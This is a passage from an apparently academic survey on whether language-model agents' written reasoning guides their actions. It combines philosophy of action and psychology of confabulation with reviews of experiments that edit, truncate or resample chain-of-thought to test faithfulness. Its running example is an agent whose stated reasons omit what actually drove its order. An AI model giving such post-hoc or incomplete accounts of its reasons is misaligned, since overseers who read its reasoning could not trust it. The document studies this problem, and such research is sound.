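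Perhaps history should not matter so much. Two models with identical weights would treat the same text identically, even if one arose by accident, so an engineer who wants to predict what the agent will do does not need to know its history. Content relevance, as defined here, depends only on what the model would do if the text had different content. This definition keeps Dretske's demand but leaves open whether his theory of how meaning gets its influence is correct.

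Requiring the content to be relevant rules out the cases of the soprano and the repeated letter, but not the climber. The meaning of the climber's thought unnerves him, and a thought about lunch would not have loosened his grip. An agent's text could have a similar effect. It might argue against A because A's solvents are explosive, and so trigger a safety filter that responds to any discussion of explosives. The filter then hands the task to a fallback program, which orders from B by default. The content of the text leads to the order the text recommended, but the argument plays no part in producing it.

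### Control while the action is under way

Harry Frankfurt rejected causal accounts of action in *The Problem of Action* (1978), arguing that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person guides it while it is happening, not on what caused it. His version of the climber example is a man at a party who plans to spill his drink as a signal to fellow robbers. Anxiety about the plan makes his hand shake, and the drink spills. On Frankfurt's account, the spill is not an action because the man was not in control of his hand, so there is no need to find a flaw in the causal chain.

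Guidance of this kind does not require intervention. In Frankfurt's example, a driver coasts downhill without touching the controls because the car's speed and direction are satisfactory. The driver is still guiding the car, because the driver is prepared and able to intervene.

This suggests a role for reasoning text that a simple causal test would miss. Suppose the supplier agent favours B from the start and would order from B even if it wrote no text. In its reasoning text, the agent checks that preference against the prices and delivery times and finds nothing wrong. Deleting the text would leave the order unchanged, but if the agent had found while writing it that B was more expensive and slower, it would have ordered from A. Like the coasting driver, the text could have corrected the outcome but did not need to. An experimenter who only deletes the text would conclude that it had no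 effect on the order, while one who replaces it with text that criticises B would see the order change.

Frankfurt's account is also harder to satisfy in long tasks than in single decisions. If an agent writes a plan, then makes fifty tool calls without consulting or adjusting it, its deliberation is not guiding those calls, even if the plan explains the first one well. Frankfurt distinguished guidance by a person from guidance by a mechanism inside the person, such as the one that widens the pupils when the light fades, but he gave no general test for telling them apart that we could apply to a language model.

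In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza made the idea of control more testable by asking what process produced an action and how that process would behave in other possible cases. The process must be receptive to reasons, meaning that it recognises them in a pattern an observer can understand. It must also be reactive, meaning that it can act on the reasons it recognises. Finally, it must be the agent's own, which they say depends on the agent having come to see itself as a fair target for praise and blame when it acts from that process.

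In the supplier agent, receptivity corresponds roughly to whether the text's recommendation follows the facts in the prompt, and reactivity to whether the order follows that recommendation. If A cut its price from $100 to $70, below B's $90, and matched B's delivery, receptive text should recommend A, and still recommend A at $60 and $50. Text that recommended A at $70 but went back to B at $60, for no understandable reason, would not be receptive.

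Fischer and Ravizza require a regular pattern of receptivity but very little reactivity. The process need only lead the agent to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in one possible case. Alfred Mele objected with the case of a man whose fear of going outside keeps him from his daughter's wedding, but who would leave the house if it caught fire. The man is reactive under their account, though he hardly seems in control when he misses the wedding. Similarly, suppose the supplier agent followed its text's recommendation of A only when B had gone out of business. We would not say that its deliberation guides its ordinary orders. Here, deliberation counts as guiding an order only if the order follows the text across a reasonable range of nearby cases.

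Responsiveness in this sense is close to explanatory faithfulness, since both concern what the agent would do in related cases. But responsiveness is a property of the process, while explanatory faithfulness depends on what a reader can learn from the text. For example, an agent might respond very well to prices but write only "B wins". Reasons would guide its orders, but the text would give a reader little basis for predicting them.

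### Taking one thing to support another

Some philosophers think that even the right kind of control is not enough, because the thinker must also see the reasons as reasons. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, defends such a requirement for inference, by which he means reasoning from some beliefs to others. According to his Taking Condition, a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that.

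Boghossian's argument begins with deviant causal chains. Suppose I see a friend, drop my coffee in surprise, and come to believe that my shirt is stained. The first belief caused the last, but I didn't infer the stain from my friend's presence. Boghossian argues that requiring a more direct connection wouldn't solve the problem. He describes a habitual depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" and regularly goes straight on to think how much suffering there is in the world. The step is direct, and the content of the first thought matters to it, but it isn't an inference because he doesn't take his fun to be evidence of suffering.

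A model could move from "B is cheaper" to an order from B in the same way as the depressive. The phrase would influence the order through its meaning, so the text would have content relevance, but nothing in the model would treat the lower price as counting in B's favour. One test for the difference is to keep the fact that B is cheaper but remove its bearing on the choice. Suppose the prompt adds that a client who doesn't care about the price will reimburse the company in full, whichever supplier it uses. An agent that had taken the lower price as a reason should now give it less weight, while one with a mere habit would go on ordering from B because B is cheaper. Failing this test would be strong evidence that the model doesn't take anything to support anything in Boghossian's sense, though passing it wouldn't establish that the model does.

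It is hard to say what taking is. If it were a belief about how premises support conclusions, young children could not reason, because they lack the concepts such a belief requires. Yet a child playing hide-and-seek can work out that his friend isn't behind the tree, since the friend would not have left his bicycle beside it if he were hiding there. Lewis Carroll's puzzle raises another difficulty. If an inference needed a further premise stating that its premises support its conclusion, then the inference from this longer list would need another, and so on without end. Similarly, adding the sentence "these facts support ordering from B" to reasoning text cannot by itself make the facts guide the order, because the model then has to use that sentence too.

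Boghossian sets aside practical reasoning, which ends in action, so we extend his condition when we apply it to an order. *Reasons for Action* (Hieronymi, 2011) covers action directly. On Hieronymi's view, roughly, we explain an action by the agent's reasons when we explain it by the considerations that the agent regarded as settling whether to do it. This requires the same kind of endorsement as Boghossian's condition, but the agent doesn't have to list everything that made those considerations seem decisive.

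Chacón Sartori (2026) argues in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that language models fail a requirement of this kind. In epistemology, the basing relation connects a belief to the grounds on which someone holds it. Chacón Sartori extends it to action, arguing that an agent understands what it is doing only if it acts correctly because its explanation is correct. In one set of experiments, language models chose settings for a compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions. Only 41% of their explanations matched the measurements, but the success rate of their actions was 31 percentage points higher. In another set, they tuned the training of machine-learning models, and 90% of their explanations were right but only 60% of their actions worked. Chacón Sartori concludes that the actions were not based on the explanations.

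That conclusion doesn't follow. In one case, a model recommended a change to a program because it expected fewer delays in fetching data from memory. The program did run faster, but for a different reason. The model may well have recommended the change because of its false expectation, just as the man boarded the plane to Ontario because of his false belief. A remedy can also be based on a correct diagnosis and still fail. The results show that the models' explanations were a poor guide to whether their actions would succeed. Testing whether the actions were based on the explanations would require changing an explanation and seeing whether the action changed with it.

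### Asking "Why?" and predicting the answer

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant view is still that explanations by reasons are causal in some way, but this view has always had opponents. The most influential is Elizabeth Anscombe, who in *Intention* (1957) characterised intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. A person can reject the question by saying "I wasn't aware I was doing that". Otherwise, the answers reveal an order in what the person is doing. For example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. For Anscombe, these answers describe what he is doing, which he knows without observing himself, rather than a mental cause that came before the movement.

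In another of her examples, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The list and the detective's record may contain the same words. But if butter is on the man's list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. The supplier agent's text could be like either one. Suppose the text concludes in favour of B and the agent then orders from A. If the text is like the list, the error is in the order, and if it is like the detective's record, the error is in the text. Much of the worry about post-hoc explanation is that text which looks like a list is really a record. Neither has to be complete to do its job, and the shopper's list needn't mention the advertisement that made him want butter.

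Others who reject the causal view say that reasons explain an action by giving the agent's goal in acting. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks that philosophers such as George Wilson and Scott Sehon have met Davidson's challenge, and so looks for a better argument for the causal view. The argument is that people's actions often match their reasons, which is easy to explain if the reasons cause the actions but otherwise seems a staggering coincidence. This works well for people's reasons but only partly for reasoning text, because the prompt may cause both the agent's text and its orders, and so make them match.

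In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett described a strategy for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will do what serves those wants. If the strategy works reliably for a wide range of behaviour, then on Dennett's view the system really has those beliefs and wants, and no further fact about its internal workings is needed. On this view, a chess program that we can predict only by assuming that it wants to protect its queen does want to protect its queen.

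Dennett's account emphasizes explanatory faithfulness more than the others do. On this account, the supplier agent ordered from B to save money if assuming that it wanted to save money predicts its orders when prices and the manager's tastes change. The text is useful if it points to the assumption that predicts best. But this reveals little about whether the text guided the order. A note written afterward, or a good guess by someone who had never seen the text, would be just as useful if it led to the same predictions. Someone who accepts Dennett's theory of what an agent's reasons are therefore still needs another test of whether the written deliberation played any part.

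### What people leave out

None of these accounts includes completeness as a condition. That might be an oversight. Psychologists have spent decades studying people's reports of their own reasons, so people are a good test case.

The best-known evidence is in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. All four pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When interviewers asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly all said no. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements, and that they answer such questions from general theories about what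 would plausibly lead someone to choose a product. In several studies, outsiders who only heard a description of the situation gave the same explanations as the participants, so the participants' reports added little to what a listener could have guessed.

In a study of what they called choice blindness, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked them why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had originally chosen was not wearing any.

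Both studies collected reports after the choice. The man's remark about earrings can't have guided his choice, because it describes the photograph he didn't choose. The remark is a post-hoc explanation, but it doesn't rule out that his earlier thoughts guided him. He may have picked the first face for its smile and said so to himself at the time. Similarly, the stocking study has no record of what the shoppers thought as they handled the stockings. A shopper may have chosen the last pair because she judged its knit to be finer. That judgement would have been false, and the pair's position at the end of the row may have helped to produce it, but it could still have been her reason.

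Reasoning text comes before the answer, so these studies do not show that it is mere storytelling, although commentators often cite them as if they did. However, an agent writes text after one tool call and reads it before the next, so an explanation that comes too late to guide one choice may still guide the next. Johansson and colleagues later found something similar in people, who became more likely to prefer a face after being tricked into explaining why they had chosen it, when in fact they had not.

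The stocking study does bear on completeness. Position significantly affected the shoppers' choices, and none of them mentioned it. If acting for a reason required an agent to mention or even know of every such influence, then no shopper who was swayed by position chose for a reason. Most other people wouldn't act for a reason on most occasions either, since many things affect us without our noticing, such as the order of a menu or the weather. It seems much less strange to conclude that a person can be guided by a reason while other influences are also at work, though some psychologists may be willing to accept the stricter requirement. Othello is an extreme case. He clearly killed Desdemona because he thought her unfaithful, but any account he gave of his reasons would omit Iago's scheme, without which he would not have killed her.

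### When an omission defeats the stated reason

Some omissions do matter. The buyer who orders from her cousin and talks only about price also leaves something out, and in her case this means that the reason she gives is not why she acted. Whether an omission matters in this way depends on how much the stated reason still contributed to the action, given the omitted influence.

Suppose four supplier agents respond to the original prompt with the same text, which recommends B on price and delivery and never mentions the manager. Their orders depend on different things. The "both" agent orders from B only if B is the better offer and the manager likes B. The "either" agent orders from B if at least one of these is true. Each agent orders from A if its condition for ordering from B is not met.

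| What the order depends on | Original prompt | A becomes the better offer | Remark about the manager removed | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The offer | B | A | B | A |
| The manager's taste | B | B | A | A |
| Both | B | A | A | A |
| Either | B | B | B | A |

For the agent that depends on the offer, the remark made no difference, and the text is complete without it. For the agent that depends on the manager's taste, the omission completely undermines the stated reason. The "both" agent's text is incomplete because it omits the remark, without which the agent would not have ordered from B. But price and delivery mattered just as much, so B's better offer was part of the reason for the order, though not the only reason. The government in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is in a similar position if it taxes sugary drinks both to reduce obesity and because some ministers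 own shares in a maker of low-sugar drinks. Citing only children's health would mislead the public, but health could still be one of the government's reasons.

The "either" agent's choice is overdetermined, and behaviour alone may not settle what its reason was. While the remark is present, making A the better offer doesn't change the agent's choice, so an experimenter who stopped there would class it with the agent that only follows the manager's taste. Removing the remark distinguishes them, because the "either" agent then follows the better offer and the other does not. This shows that the offer can affect the "either" agent's choice. Whether the offer, the manager's taste or both did so on the original occasion depends on what happened inside the agent.

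An omitted influence can also work through the text, as when the remark inclines the model to write a case for B and the order follows it. If the model would have written a case for A had A been the better offer, the remark was at most a partial influence, and price and delivery still helped guide the order. If the model would instead have found another argument for B, such as its reliability, then price and delivery guided nothing, even though the text containing them guided the order. People do this when they look for arguments for what they already want. Deliberation can therefore guide an action even when the considerations in it do not, and experimenters will miss this if they edit only the text and don't also change the facts it cites.

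### Whether language models can have reasons at all

All of this assumes that a language model could in principle act for a reason. Keshet (2026) denies this in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. The argument is about moral responsibility, which Keshet says requires an agent that can commit itself to a course of action and regard the action as its own. Such an agent must have states that mean something to the agent itself, as a person's thought about a dog does, unlike a thermometer's reading. Keshet accepts that reasoning models write out alternatives and choose among them, but considers this statistical selection, because the models choose by likelihood, consistency or an outside score and never recognise a reason as a reason.

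Moral responsibility, in Keshet's sense, requires more than acting for a reason. A small child who fetches a chair to reach the biscuits is acting for a reason, but few people would hold the child responsible in that sense. The case against responsibility therefore doesn't automatically count against guidance. Keshet considers the compatibilist view, associated with Fischer and Ravizza, that freedom consists in responsiveness to reasons, and replies that statistical correlations govern a model's behaviour "rather than reasons-responsive control". But a statistical process can also be responsive to reasons. Whether it is depends on how it would behave if the reasons were different, and we can only find that out by studying particular models. A description of the architecture can't settle the question, just as it couldn't for those who argued from self-conditioning to the opposite conclusion.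 Keshet also states that developers do not use sampling during training. That is true of the first stage but not of reinforcement learning, which works on the model's own sampled attempts.

Keshet's point about commitment is harder to answer. A model may tell one user that people ought to keep their promises and then justify breaking them to another, and nothing requires it to reconcile the two. If acting for reasons involves endorsing them as one's own and continuing to do so on later occasions, the supplier agent probably doesn't qualify, however its reasoning text affects its orders.

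*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view. Kempt and Lavie understand reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, which they think can be purely a matter of behaviour. Models learned to imitate people thinking aloud, and this imitation lets them test a line of thought, find errors in it and correct themselves. On this view, intentionality and understanding are useful but not necessary. People, too, learn much of their reasoning by copying others and apply rules of thumb that they could not justify. Kempt and Lavie concede that the models' reasoning is brittle and lacks common sense, but point out that most people do not reason at Newton's level either.

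This is a reasonable way to use the word "reasoning", but reasoning in this sense need not guide an action. A model might reason this way, write down every step, and then place its order because of the manager's remark. Kempt and Lavie also accept that meaningless filler can sometimes replace the written steps without worsening the result. In those cases, the content of the steps doesn't produce the result.

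Millière and Buckner think the dispute depends largely on which account of reasoning one starts from. On accounts they consider demanding, such as Boghossian's, the case that language models reason is tenuous, partly because it is unclear whether models have beliefs and intentions. Many philosophers reject those accounts as over-intellectualised because they exclude animals and much unconscious human thought. More modest accounts focus on the kind of computation that leads from one representation to the next. Nicholas Shea, for example, distinguishes transitions that depend on particular contents, like completing a familiar proverb, from procedures that work the same way whatever the contents are. A supplier agent with a general method for finding the lower of two prices is reasoning in this second sense, while one that has merely learned to associate "B" with "cheap" is not. Millière and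 Buckner find the evidence that transformers can meet such standards increasingly suggestive, though more in principle than in practice. They also report that models, like people, judge arguments more accurately when the logic agrees with prior expectations about what is true, so susceptibility to irrelevant influences does not distinguish models from people.

According to Patrick Butlin, a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs for their value in reaching a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably meet that standard. Having desires would require more, including a coherent set of goals that the system acquired through learning. A purchasing agent that gets its goal from the company's prompt doesn't meet that requirement. This matters on a strict reading of Davidson, because one of the two parts of a reason is something the agent wants.

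These disagreements are mostly about whether a model can have reasons at all. Whoever is right, an agent whose order would change if its argument changed is different from one whose order would not. Someone who agrees with Keshet can say that the argument guides the first agent the way a route planner's calculation guides a car, and will still want to know which kind of agent is doing the ordering.

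### The accounts side by side

The table lists what each account requires for reasoning text to guide an action. Most of the accounts were not written with text in mind, so several entries extend the original claims to cover it.

| Account | Causal relevance | Content relevance | Completeness | Explanatory faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: reasons cause actions in the right way | Yes, unless a backup cause hides it | Probably part of "the right way" | No | No |
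| Dretske: meaning must do causal work | Yes | Yes, and learning must have given the meaning its role | No | No |
| Frankfurt: control during the action | Yes, but the power to correct the action is enough | Yes, since objections in the text must be able to change the action | No | No |
| Fischer and Ravizza: responsiveness to reasons | Yes, in the process that actually operated | Yes, across a range of cases | No | Partly: behaviour must follow an intelligible pattern, but the text need not reveal it |
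| Boghossian and Hieronymi: taking considerations as reasons | Yes | Yes, and the agent must take them to support the act | No | No |
| Anscombe: the question "Why?" | No | No, but the act must answer to the text as to a shopping list | No | Partly: the answer shows what the agent is trying to do |
| Dennett: successful prediction | No | No | No | Yes, though other evidence could replace the text |

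## Experiments that change the reasoning text

Most of these accounts require deliberation to have some causal influence on the action. To test whether reasoning text influences the answer, experimenters change the text and see whether the answer changes more often than it does between ordinary runs. An unchanged answer is much harder to interpret, and most disagreements about these experiments concern such answers.

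### Four basic edits

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four ways of editing a model's reasoning text that many later experiments have adapted. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight sets, on subjects including school science, algebra and logic. It wrote roughly four sentences of reasoning for each question.

| Edit | One possible result | The opposite result |
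|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short and ask for the answer | The answer changes, so the missing part was still affecting it | The answer stays the same, so the model may have settled on it earlier |
| Put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there | The answer changes, so the model was probably not ignoring the text | The answer stays the same, so the model may have ignored the mistake or corrected it |
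| Paraphrase the beginning and let the model continue | Accuracy falls, so the exact wording may have carried information that readers can't see | Accuracy holds, so the wording probably carried no such information |
| Replace the text with dots | Accuracy is higher than with no text, so the model benefits from extra room to compute | Accuracy is no higher, so extra room alone does not explain why reasoning helps |

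The effects of the first two edits varied widely between question sets. On algebra problems, the model's answer after its full reasoning differed from its answer with no reasoning more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the figure was below 10%. The sets fell in nearly the same order when ranked by the effect of inserted mistakes. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and chose a wrong option.

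Accuracy was no higher with dots in place of the reasoning text than with no text, and paraphrasing the text made little difference. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginning of each text because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, which the model would have repeated. Experiments that edit the middle of a text but leave its conclusion in place have the same problem.

Reasoning text can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate overall. On the logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet cutting the text short changed the answer more often than on any other question set except algebra. The text must have turned right answers into wrong ones almost as often as it turned wrong answers into right ones. Lanham and colleagues also found that reasoning usually changed smaller models' answers more often than it changed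 their largest model's, perhaps because the largest could answer more of the questions without it.

The researchers intended each test to rule out only one way the text might misrepresent the model's reasoning. They had no independent knowledge of how the model reached its answers, so they couldn't say how much weight each test deserved.

### A wrong digit in a sum

The mistake test counts any change in the answer. Addition problems allow a stricter test, because an experimenter can calculate exactly what the model should write next if it is using an altered number. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers made 256 standard texts that followed the model's usual way of adding two three-digit numbers and differed only in their numbers.

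To compute 231 + 452, a model might write reasoning text that adds 400 to get 631, 50 to get 681 and 2 to get 683. The text would then state that the sum is 683 and repeat 683 as the number to output. Suppose an experimenter changes the 631 at the start of the second addition to 731. If the model relies on this number, it should write 781 next; otherwise, it will still write 681.

The model wrote the altered result 39.3% of the time, averaged over five steps. At the first copying step, where it only had to repeat the sum it had just computed, it copied the altered number about half the time and gave the original sum otherwise. Kang and colleagues conclude that at least half the time the model had already reached its answer independently of the text. But the unaltered part of the text still contained the last addition, 681 + 2, so the model could have got the original sum, 683, from there.

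In a second experiment, the researchers let the model finish its reasoning after the edit. Two people sorted 60 of the results into four kinds, and a language model then sorted all 3,072.

| What the model did after the edit | Sorted by people | Sorted by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Correction: it pointed out the error and fixed it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through: it carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
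| Recovery: it added a step that cancelled the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override: it carried the error through its working, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one recovery, an edit changed the text so that it added 500 to 252 instead of adding 175 in parts. The model then subtracted 325 and reached the correct total of 427, without mentioning the error. It probably chose 325 because it already had the total or had worked out the difference from the prompt. The 60 texts that people sorted came from only five sums, each edited in 12 places, so the smaller percentages in that column are rough.

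Kang and colleagues treat recovery and override as signs that the model was justifying an answer it already had. They treat correction and follow-through as signs of reasoning, but admit that correction is ambiguous, because the model may have noticed either that one addition was wrong or that the text would lead to a different total from the one it had already calculated. They also criticise the mistake test for looking only at the final answer. A model that finds the mistake and works from the corrected figure has used its text, but under this test, its unchanged answer counts as evidence that it did not.

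### When the edit changes how the model computes

In the standard texts, the result of the first addition appears twice, once as a result and once at the start of the second addition. When Kang and colleagues changed only the first copy, the next number followed the change 9.4% of the time. It did so 21.1% of the time when they changed only the second copy, and every time when they changed both. Changing only the last statement of the sum never changed the final answer the model gave the user, but changing the last two statements changed it 99.2% of the time.

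This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes are each enough to produce the result, so removing one doesn't change it. An experimenter who changed only one copy at a time would conclude that the text had little influence, even though the two copies together completely determined the next number. Kang and colleagues suspect that when the copies disagree, the model usually uses the numbers in the prompt instead.

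If so, the edit itself creates a disagreement between the copies, and that disagreement changes which information the model uses. Two further experiments, both on the second addition, support this. In the first, the experimenters kept the text unchanged but replaced the model's activations at the relevant number, one layer at a time, with activations from a run on the altered number. Replacements in roughly layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered result, while earlier and later ones mostly produced the original. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers check whether a number fits its surroundings. A replacement after that check would go undetected, and one in the last layers would come too late to affect the result.

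In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 unedited sums, then forced it to use those patterns on the edited ones. The altered result now appeared 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% with its normal attention. Patterns from other edited sums gave only 14.7%, so fixing the attention does not by itself explain the increase. The model apparently gives less attention than usual to a number that doesn't fit.

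GPT-OSS-20B may depend on its written numbers in ordinary runs even if it ignores them when someone changes them. The evidence for this is good but narrow. Forcing attention into a fixed pattern is itself an artificial intervention, and most other steps showed weaker effects. The sums were also easy enough for the model to do without writing anything.

### Removing one step at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) asked 16 models to answer questions step by step, then deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time. On 486 medical questions, deleting a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6-R's answer only 1.7% of the time. When they kept one sentence and deleted all the others, Claude still gave its original answer 88.9% of the time. They call such reasoning decorative.

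In one example, a 61-year-old man falls ill two weeks after a heart procedure. The reasoning lists his symptoms and test results, and its last step names the diagnosis. If the third step, which reports a raised count of one type of white blood cell, is deleted, the model can still copy the diagnosis from the last step. The blood count also remains in the question, which the experimenters present again with the remaining steps, so the model can reread the case and may reason about it again from the start. The most likely explanation of the results is that Claude can answer most of these questions with little or no help from its reasoning text. This doesn't settle whether the text influenced the answer the first time.

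Basu and Chakraborty consider the objection that the reasoning might contain several independent routes to the answer. They argue that with *k* such routes, deleting a step can break at most one of them, so deletions should change the answer at most 1/*k* of the time. For GPT-5.4 on film reviews, where deletions changed 0.1% of answers, they infer at least 1,000 routes and call this absurd. But their formula implies at most 1,000 routes. Two are enough for deletions never to change the answer, because whichever route a deletion breaks, the other still leads to the answer. The two copies of the number in the addition experiment are a real example.

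*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) partly addresses the problem of backups by testing each step twice, once with the other steps intact and once with small random changes to the numbers in those steps. A step that has a backup may have no effect in the first test but a clear effect in the second. The method can still miss a backup in the prompt. Testing every combination of steps is rarely practical, because even a text with ten steps has 1,023 combinations to delete.

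A model can also restore deleted information. If an experimenter deletes "B costs $90" from the supplier agent's text, the agent can find the price in the prompt and write it again. Basu and Chakraborty accept that their estimate would be biased if a model recognised that its reasoning was incomplete and compensated. They think this is unlikely because shuffling the sentences gave similar results to deleting one. But shuffling leaves all the information in the text, so a model has less to compensate for.

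The edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write, so its response reveals little about its normal behaviour. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), the experimenters make a cleaner edit by placing a hint at the start of the reasoning text and letting the model write the rest. The prompt stays the same, so they can attribute a changed answer to the hint. They say the model continues as though it had written the hint itself, as it would with any inserted text. But the addition experiments suggest that a model may treat sentences differently depending on whether they fit, so the inserted text might have more or less influence than the model's usual reasoning.

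### Resampling a step

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid unnatural text by letting the model write all of it. They compare how a text is likely to end before and after the model adds a particular step. Their measure comes from reinforcement learning, where it is called the advantage:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here *s* is the prompt and all the reasoning so far, and *a* is the next step. V(s) is the chance that the model, continuing from *s*, will reach the same final answer as in the original run. Q(s,a) is that chance once the model has added *a*. Du and colleagues estimated these chances by having the model finish the text 50 times from each point.

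Suppose the supplier agent has compared prices, and 30 of 50 continuations from that point end in an order from B, so V(s) is 0.6. The agent next writes that B also delivers sooner, and 45 of 50 continuations after that sentence end in an order from B. Q(s,a) is then 0.9, so the advantage of the sentence is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

In a competition geometry problem, one model wrote at step 220, "maybe I made an error in the problem setup". This had no effect on its chance of reaching its eventual answer. At step 305 it wrote, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". This led to a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. A reader would have had little reason to think either sentence mattered more than the other.

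Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the chance by more than 10 percentage points, with at least 95% confidence. Only about 2% of steps in their main set of mathematics answers were consequential. They then asked other language models to find those steps by reading the text, and scored each judge higher for finding more of them and raising fewer false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.02. A perfect judge would score below 1 because the estimates of importance contain random error.

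The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of what was achievable on familiar sets of questions. Training helped a lot when the original answer was wrong, with trained judges scoring 0.28 to 0.30, about half the achievable score. When the answer was right, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10 out of an achievable 0.51 to 0.64. The trained judges may have done better on wrong answers partly because the consequential step there was often the one that stated the final answer, which made it easier to identify. A fluent explanation is therefore a poor guide to which of its sentences mattered, at least for these judges and the small Qwen models whose reasoning they read.

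A step can also have zero advantage even when the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues describe a model evaluating a logical expression that it always gets right. One step works out part of the expression, and a different result there might have led to a wrong answer. But the model always writes that step correctly, so V(s) already accounts for it and the advantage is zero. Similarly, if the supplier agent always notes that B is cheaper before ordering from B, that sentence may have zero advantage even if reversing it would switch every order to A.

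This affects one of Du and colleagues' broader conclusions. When they turned on a small model's thinking mode, the share of responses that were likely to be correct from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But a high chance of success at the first step shows only that the model will probably succeed, and it may do so by reliably writing the reasoning it needs.

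### What a changed answer leaves open

A changed answer shows that the reasoning text is causally relevant, but not that its content is. The filler test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces all the reasoning with three dots and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. This removes nearly all the length along with the content, so a model that used the text only for extra computation would pass the test. A long row of dots would preserve the length, but the paper doesn't use one because an earlier study found that repeated filler gave less reliable results.

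An answer can also change because it was unstable. In Basu and Chakraborty's experiment, deleting one sentence of the reasoning changed the answers of Nvidia's Nemotron-Ultra to medical questions 73% of the time, but the model got only 26% of the questions right. A model that is close to guessing may change its answer after almost any disturbance, including the new format in which the experimenters presented the question, so the 73% may not show strong dependence on the text. To measure the effect of the deletions, one would also have to present the complete reasoning in that format and see how often the answer changed.

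Even an edit that changes only the meaning can give a misleading result, because the supplier agent may just copy the conclusion stated in its reasoning text. It would be more informative to reverse the price comparison, delete the conclusion and let the agent write a new one. Other edits could change the names or the length but keep the argument, to test whether they have the same effect.

The best evidence of content relevance in these experiments is that GPT-OSS-20B wrote exactly the number that followed from the two altered copies. Length, format and general confusion could not have produced that number so reliably. But the result concerns only one step of a calculation, and doesn't show that arguments about suppliers or diagnoses influence a model in the same way.

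### Edits to agents' reasoning

Few experiments edit an agent's reasoning and record what the agent then does. These experiments are harder to run than experiments on answers because an action can change the agent's surroundings. For example, to fairly compare the orders an agent places with and without an edit, an experimenter has to restore the same stock, prices and messages before each order. In a long task, an edit may also affect a later action only because it changed an earlier one.

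*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models choose moves in a board game. Players take turns filling any empty square on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. Before moving, the models wrote about candidate moves, the opponent's possible replies and their own replies to those. The researchers removed parts of this text from three models' reasoning and had each model choose its move again.

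| Text removed | How often the move changed, for each model |
|---|---|
| The statement of the final decision | Between 0% and 2.1% for all three |
| That statement and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| That statement and the longest analysis of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| That statement and only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |

The text clearly influenced the moves, and the effect depended on which text the experimenters removed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the deeper analysis had a negligible effect. In separate work on 13 models, they tried to predict moves from the reasoning. For every model, a formula that scored only the position right after each candidate move predicted moves more accurately than one that also used the later replies.

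The deletions alone are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they look. A model may examine four replies, judge that its move is strong and then play it. Deleting the replies while keeping the judgement tests whether the replies have any further influence, but they may already have produced the judgement. Restoring the shallow analysis also restores the name of the chosen move, so a model that favours moves its text mentions would behave the same way as one that uses the analysis. Turning the favourable comments into criticism would help to tell the two apart.

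In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the carmaker Li Auto studied models that turn camera images and instructions into driving decisions or robot movements. When they replaced a model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning but kept the images the same, its score on navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. They report that extra text alone does not explain the drop, and their controls include random and irrelevant reasoning. However, the incorrect reasoning may have recommended a wrong manoeuvre, in which case the model could have made the error just by copying it.

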